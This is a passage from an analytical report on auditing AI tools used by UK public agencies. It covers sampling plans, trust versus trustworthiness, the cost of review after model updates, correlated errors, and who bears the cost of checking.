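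The plan also responds only to the errors that reviewers find. If the tool gets 3% of outputs wrong and reviewers catch a third of the errors in the outputs they check, the amount of checking is what it would be for a 1% error rate. Staff then check 13% of outputs instead of 53%, and about 2.9% of outputs are still wrong, compared with 3% with no checking. A reviewer who approves everything unread would keep the agency checking only 5% of outputs indefinitely. Reviewers also have a reason to overlook errors, since reporting one means at least 100 more checks. False alarms increase the amount of checking. If reviewers wrongly flag 2% of correct outputs, even a perfect tool would need checks on 28% of its output.

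In the 1940s, the US Census Bureau used a related plan to control errors in coding and punching cards, clerical work that is closer to AI output than factory goods are (Girshick, 1948, *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*). For example, staff might check one randomly chosen item from each group of 20 until they find two errors. If that takes at least 100 groups, they start again. If it takes only 40, they check every item in the next 60 groups, or 1,200 items, before starting again.

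These settings keep the long-run error rate after checking below 1.9%, even if errors cluster or the process changes, provided reviewers catch and correct every error in the items they check. But Girshick warns that quality can still be very uneven. The 1.9% limit applies to the long-run average, so most of a bad week's output could still go out unchecked, and the full checking that followed would apply only to later items.

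## Whether auditing earns trust, and whether trust lowers the cost

Dodge's plan cuts checking by a fixed rule after a run of correct outputs. A looser argument treats auditing as an investment, which costs a lot at first and pays off once people have good reason to trust the tool. It has four premises:

1. Audits show how reliable the tool is.
2. Staff and the public adjust their trust to what the audits show.
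3. Where trust is justified, the agency can check less.
4. The audit overhead therefore falls with time.

The premises that auditing earns trust and that trust lowers the cost of auditing are each partly true. But "trust" can mean how much people rely on a tool or how much it deserves their reliance, and the argument works only if people rely more on tools that deserve it more.

### Trust and trustworthiness

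The philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* separates trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that pollsters can measure easily. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide their dishonesty or other failings. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, define it by honesty, competence and reliability. On this view, the aim is to trust the trustworthy and mistrust everyone else, rather than simply to increase trust, which would not have helped the investors Bernie Madoff defrauded.

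O'Neill also points out that people can mistrust bank managers in general and still have good reason to trust a particular one. Similarly, a caseworker at the Barring Service may think well of the tool after hearing that it is 98% accurate, but still has to decide whether to rely on one particular summary, perhaps of a file full of handwriting.

An agency that wants to check less needs evidence that the tool is trustworthy. Public confidence is no substitute for that evidence, because it doesn't reduce errors. It matters for other reasons, such as its effect on whether people respond to a consultation.

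### Auditing what is easy to audit

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, studied how institutions changed as auditing spread. According to a case study in the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, he found that organisations made themselves easier to audit by adding numerical measures of performance. Value-for-money audits were supposed to examine whether policies worked, but tended to focus on measurable outputs and cost-efficiency.

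*There is no such thing as an audit society* (Maltby, 2007) rejects outright Power's wider thesis that Britain had become an "audit society". Power's narrower point about measurement can be right even if that thesis is wrong, and AI audits already provide examples. The Home Office scores omissions in asylum summaries but does not fail a summary for them. Among the performance indicators that the 12 European audit offices found, most measured efficiency.

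Suppose 6% of a tool's summaries contain a wrong fact, another 4% leave out something important, and the auditors mark only wrong facts. The developers respond by making the summaries shorter, which leaves fewer statements that could be wrong but more gaps:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a wrong fact | 6% | 1% |
| Summaries with an important omission | 4% | 8% |
| Error rate the audit reports | 6% | 1% |
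| Actual error rate | 10% | 9% |

Even if nobody cheated, the audit would show a sixfold improvement in a tool that had barely improved, because the developers had fixed the errors the agency told them about.

Power's finding is a good reason to audit omissions, even though they take longer to find. It does not justify abandoning audits altogether, as Michigan's unmeasured fraud findings show. An output audit supports the first premise only for the kinds of error that its reviewers look for and can recognise.

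### What makes people trust a tool

O'Neill observed in 2009 that public trust had fallen during two or three decades of stricter accountability. By 2017, O'Neill thought the evidence for a crisis of trust was mixed at best and that polls had changed little in recent years. Neither account gives much support to the idea that more auditing automatically produces more trust. They also don't prove that accountability lowers trust, because scandals could have caused both the new rules and the mistrust.

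The Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) reports what people thought of these uses of AI before the department built its consultation tool. In July and August 2023, researchers held three workshops with 71 members of the public and interviewed 19 other people. Most participants were comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses. They were more divided about AI drafting replies to letters, mainly because they doubted it could show empathy.

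For many participants, this comfort depended on a person checking the output. Some feared that officials would become overconfident in the AI and stop reviewing its output thoroughly, a tendency known as automation bias. A minority replied that poor checking probably existed already. Participants also said that speed was worth little without accuracy, and wanted proof that the AI worked before the department used it. The department had no results to show them yet, so they were reacting to a promise of checking rather than to a measured error rate.

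Nesta's later discussions were about Consult, a tool that already existed. *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports that the share of the 144 participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% at the start to 45% at the end, an increase of about 16 people. Participants spent three and a half hours watching videos and talking with others, and there was no comparison group, so the rise can't be attributed to any particular piece of evidence. Even after hearing how the developers managed the risks, only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk, although 60% felt positive about the tool.

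People who use AI to make decisions don't reliably adjust their trust to accuracy figures either. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, describes research in which people treated an AI as less reliable than it was, even after seeing statistics showing its high accuracy. Other people trust AI too much, like the recruiters who stopped paying attention when they had the better AI.

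### Trust in the human checker

People also trust AI more when a human is involved, whether or not the human improves the result. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* compares two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatment, one that follows the plans automatically and one where doctors review them. The article reports strong evidence that people are more comfortable with arrangements like the second, but much less evidence that the reviewer reduces the risks.

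In the article's hypothetical example, the AI is right in 90% of cases and the doctors in 80%. If their mistakes are independent, only the AI is right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2) and only the doctor is right in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). A doctor who overruled the AI at every disagreement would reduce the accuracy of the final decisions from 90% to 80%. Patients might still prefer a hospital where doctors did this, but trust based only on the doctor's presence would be unwarranted.

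A caseworker who opens the file has an advantage over these doctors, because the file usually shows whether a summary is right. But the public can't see whether the caseworker opened it. An institution can say that a human checked the output after either a ten-second sign-off or a careful review, so both could produce the same trust.

The transport department's researchers tested three labels for letters drafted with AI, and two of the labels mentioned human review. By far the most popular label ended with "It has been fully checked by a human." The department now uses AI to draft initial replies to public enquiries, according to Think Digital Partners' *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026). If it decided that a good record justified checking only a tenth of the replies, that label would be false for the rest.

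This is a serious problem for the investment argument. If people trust the tool because someone checks everything, the agency can't use their trust as a reason to stop checking everything. Nesta similarly limits its findings on Consult to the tool's current form, and says the public would need to assess it again if humans no longer approved the themes.

Publishing audit results could give people a better basis for trust, and the Department for Transport released its evaluation of the consultation tool partly for that purpose. It cites a 2024 survey in which only 30% of adults agreed they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks. The department was unusually open about the tool's weaknesses in the evaluation, but Think Digital Partners reduced the findings to accuracy of "up to 90 percent". That figure probably refers to the share of themes the tool found when officials could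 see its answers. In the blind tests, the share was 75%.

O'Neill objects that non-experts can't use much public reporting to judge whom to trust. Accountability systems that provide poor or unintelligible evidence "do not earn their keep". A statement that specialists compared 300 randomly chosen letters with their files and found six serious errors would be easier to judge than an F1 score. The institution should also report what the specialists counted as serious and how many planted errors they caught.

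### How long a good record lasts

An agency with a good record can justify checking less if the record still applies. Suppose it checked 300 letters last year and found no errors, which by the rule of three puts the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. That result is still good evidence if nothing relevant has changed, but it may be very weak evidence if the vendor has replaced the model.

Statisticians can discount old evidence by giving it a weight *w* between 0 and 1, a method known as a *power prior*. With *m* clean cases from last year and *n* from this year, the upper limit on the error rate becomes about

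3 / (n + w × m)

To keep the limit at 1%, the agency needs no new letters if w is 1, 150 clean ones if w is 0.5, and 300 if w is 0. Trust in a past record can therefore reduce checking by up to 300 letters. The record doesn't determine w, so someone has to judge how closely the model, the task and the cases still resemble last year's, and a manager who wants a smaller sample has a reason to choose a high value. If the agency set w to 1 and checked no new letters, it would also be unable to find out that the value was too high.

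A small agency may never benefit from earned trust. If it sends 50 letters a month and the vendor updates the model every six months, it will send 300 letters between updates. To show that fewer than 1% of those are wrong without relying on evidence from before the update, it would have to check 189 of them (63%) and find no errors. It would then have to start again after the next update.

Measures that increase public trust can make earlier accuracy results out of date. Many of Nesta's participants were uneasy about relying on an American company's model. Consult's developers replied that they were testing alternatives and could change the model if it no longer met the public's needs. Switching might reassure people, but the old model's accuracy results would not automatically apply to the new one, so Nesta advises the developers to evaluate the tool again if they switch.

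Some checks have to continue however good the audit results are. The minister instructed asylum decision-makers to read all the evidence, with no exception for accurate summaries, and the EU AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems still apply after clean audits. An agency bound by such rules can audit fewer outputs, but it can't reduce the review that probably takes up most of the time.

### The part of the cost that remains

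The overhead also can't fall to zero. An agency has to keep sampling to detect drift, and it owes an answer to people who ask about their own case. A claimant can't learn from a 99% accuracy rate whether their own letter was correct, so someone has to open the file and check.

Suppose an agency sends 10,000 routine letters a month. Reading each one before it goes out takes 6 minutes, or 1,000 hours a month in total. Every month the agency also audits 100 letters and answers 100 queries, at 30 minutes each, which adds another 100 hours. After a period of good results it stops the full review, but it restarts it for a time whenever the model changes. If full review lasts *r* months after each change and the model changes every *u* months, the average number of hours a month is

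100 + 1,000 × r/u

| Model changes every | Full review for two months after each change | Full review for half a month after each change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 183 hours | 121 hours |
| 12 months | 267 hours | 142 hours |
| 6 months | 433 hours | 183 hours |
| 3 months | 767 hours | 267 hours |

All of these are well below the 1,100 hours a month that permanent full review would take, so the investment is worthwhile in this example. But after the overhead first falls, it rises again with every change, even as the agency gains experience. Under the two-month rule, moving from yearly to quarterly updates would nearly triple an agency's average overhead, even if every version of the model were accurate.

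The agency can shorten the period of full review by testing each new model on old files. This testing is the part of auditing most like an investment. The files and their reference answers take a lot of work to prepare, but the agency can reuse them, along with its marking rules and trained reviewers, and all of these keep much of their value even if nobody trusts the tool.

Consultations also require a minimum amount of staff time, because a faster model won't reduce the time an official needs to read a sample of responses. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50 to 70% of the cost and time needed to respond to a medium-sized consultation. The tool saves proportionally more on large consultations, because reviewing the themes, writing the report and managing the project have partly fixed costs.

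Outside scrutiny will probably add to the work of checking before it replaces any internal checks. The National Audit Office's *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) describes AI systems as "capable of evolving over time" and makes informing public trust in them central to the office's role. The office expects examining government AI to become a routine part of its audits only between 2030 and 2035. Until then, most agencies that want to check less will have to rely mainly on their own evidence.

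### The double-standard objection

A manager might reasonably object that nobody audits the staff this way. Many offices have never checked a random sample of their caseworkers' summaries, and few could say how often those summaries are wrong. The transport department's researchers concluded that the public would probably hold AI to a higher standard of accountability than people. Yet when people analyse a large consultation, they sometimes read only a sample of the responses, while the department's tool processes all of them.

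The usual reply is that a single model's mistake can affect every case. Suppose the rules on barring referrals change, and each of the Barring Service's 16 caseworkers has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the change. The AI also has a 5% chance. Each caseworker handles 75 of the 1,200 monthly referrals, and for simplicity the change affects all of them:

| | 16 caseworkers | One AI model |
|---|---|---|
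| Average number of referrals affected | 60 | 60 |
| Chance that at least 300 are affected | 0.7% | 5% |
| Chance that all 1,200 are affected | almost zero | 5% |

The average harm is the same, but with the AI the service has a one in twenty chance of getting every case wrong. Guarding against that is sensible, particularly just after a change to the rules or the model.

This reply has limits because staff also share mistakes when they use the same template or follow the same bad instruction, as Michigan's did when they averaged wages. A mistake that affects every case is also the easiest kind to find by sampling. An auditor who understood the new rule would see it in the first file, whereas a small sample could easily miss one confused caseworker's 75 files. The risk of repeated errors therefore justifies prompt sampling after each change, but not necessarily a bigger sample all year. It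 also doesn't show that the acceptable error rate should be lower for AI than for people.

The better answer to the objection is to sample the work of both staff and the AI tool. Benefit agencies already do this when they check payments for mistakes made by either people or computers. The tool's net saving depends on how many more errors go uncaught with it than without it, and an agency can't calculate that if it has never measured its staff's error rate. If staff make more errors than the tool, requiring them to correct it by judgement alone could make the results worse, as in the example of the imaginary doctors.

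### Who pays for checking and who gains from the speed

The department expects its consultation tool to save £1.5 million to £4 million a year if all its consultations use it. Highways Magazine reports that these are "opportunity cost" savings, meaning staff time freed for other work rather than budget cuts. Many participants in the 2023 research suspected that "efficiency" meant job losses. Nesta's participants asked what the savings would pay for, and Nesta advises departments to track the money and show how it benefits the public.

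People who write to the department may gain from a faster reply, since its target for replying was 20 days at the time of the research. The benefit to people who answer consultations is less certain. Several of the transport organisations interviewed in 2023 blamed delays on ministers' decisions, not on the time taken to analyse responses. They cared more about someone properly considering their responses. If they are right, the department will get most of the benefit of the time saved, while respondents will bear the risk that the tool misreads them.

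This division gives an agency an incentive to check too little, even if it measures its error rate. The agency could reduce that incentive by charging the cost of correcting errors to the team that reports the saving, or by setting aside part of the saving for audits before anyone spends it elsewhere.

The amount of checking needed can be small. The department runs about 55 consultations a year and has made the formal check of the tool's mapping optional. Checking 10,000 randomly chosen responses a year, about 180 per consultation, would take about 22 working days at 58 seconds each. At the £267 a day implied by the government's figures for manual analysis, the work would cost about £5,800, or 0.4% of the lowest estimate of the savings. Blind review would take longer, but at two minutes a response it would cost only about £12,000.
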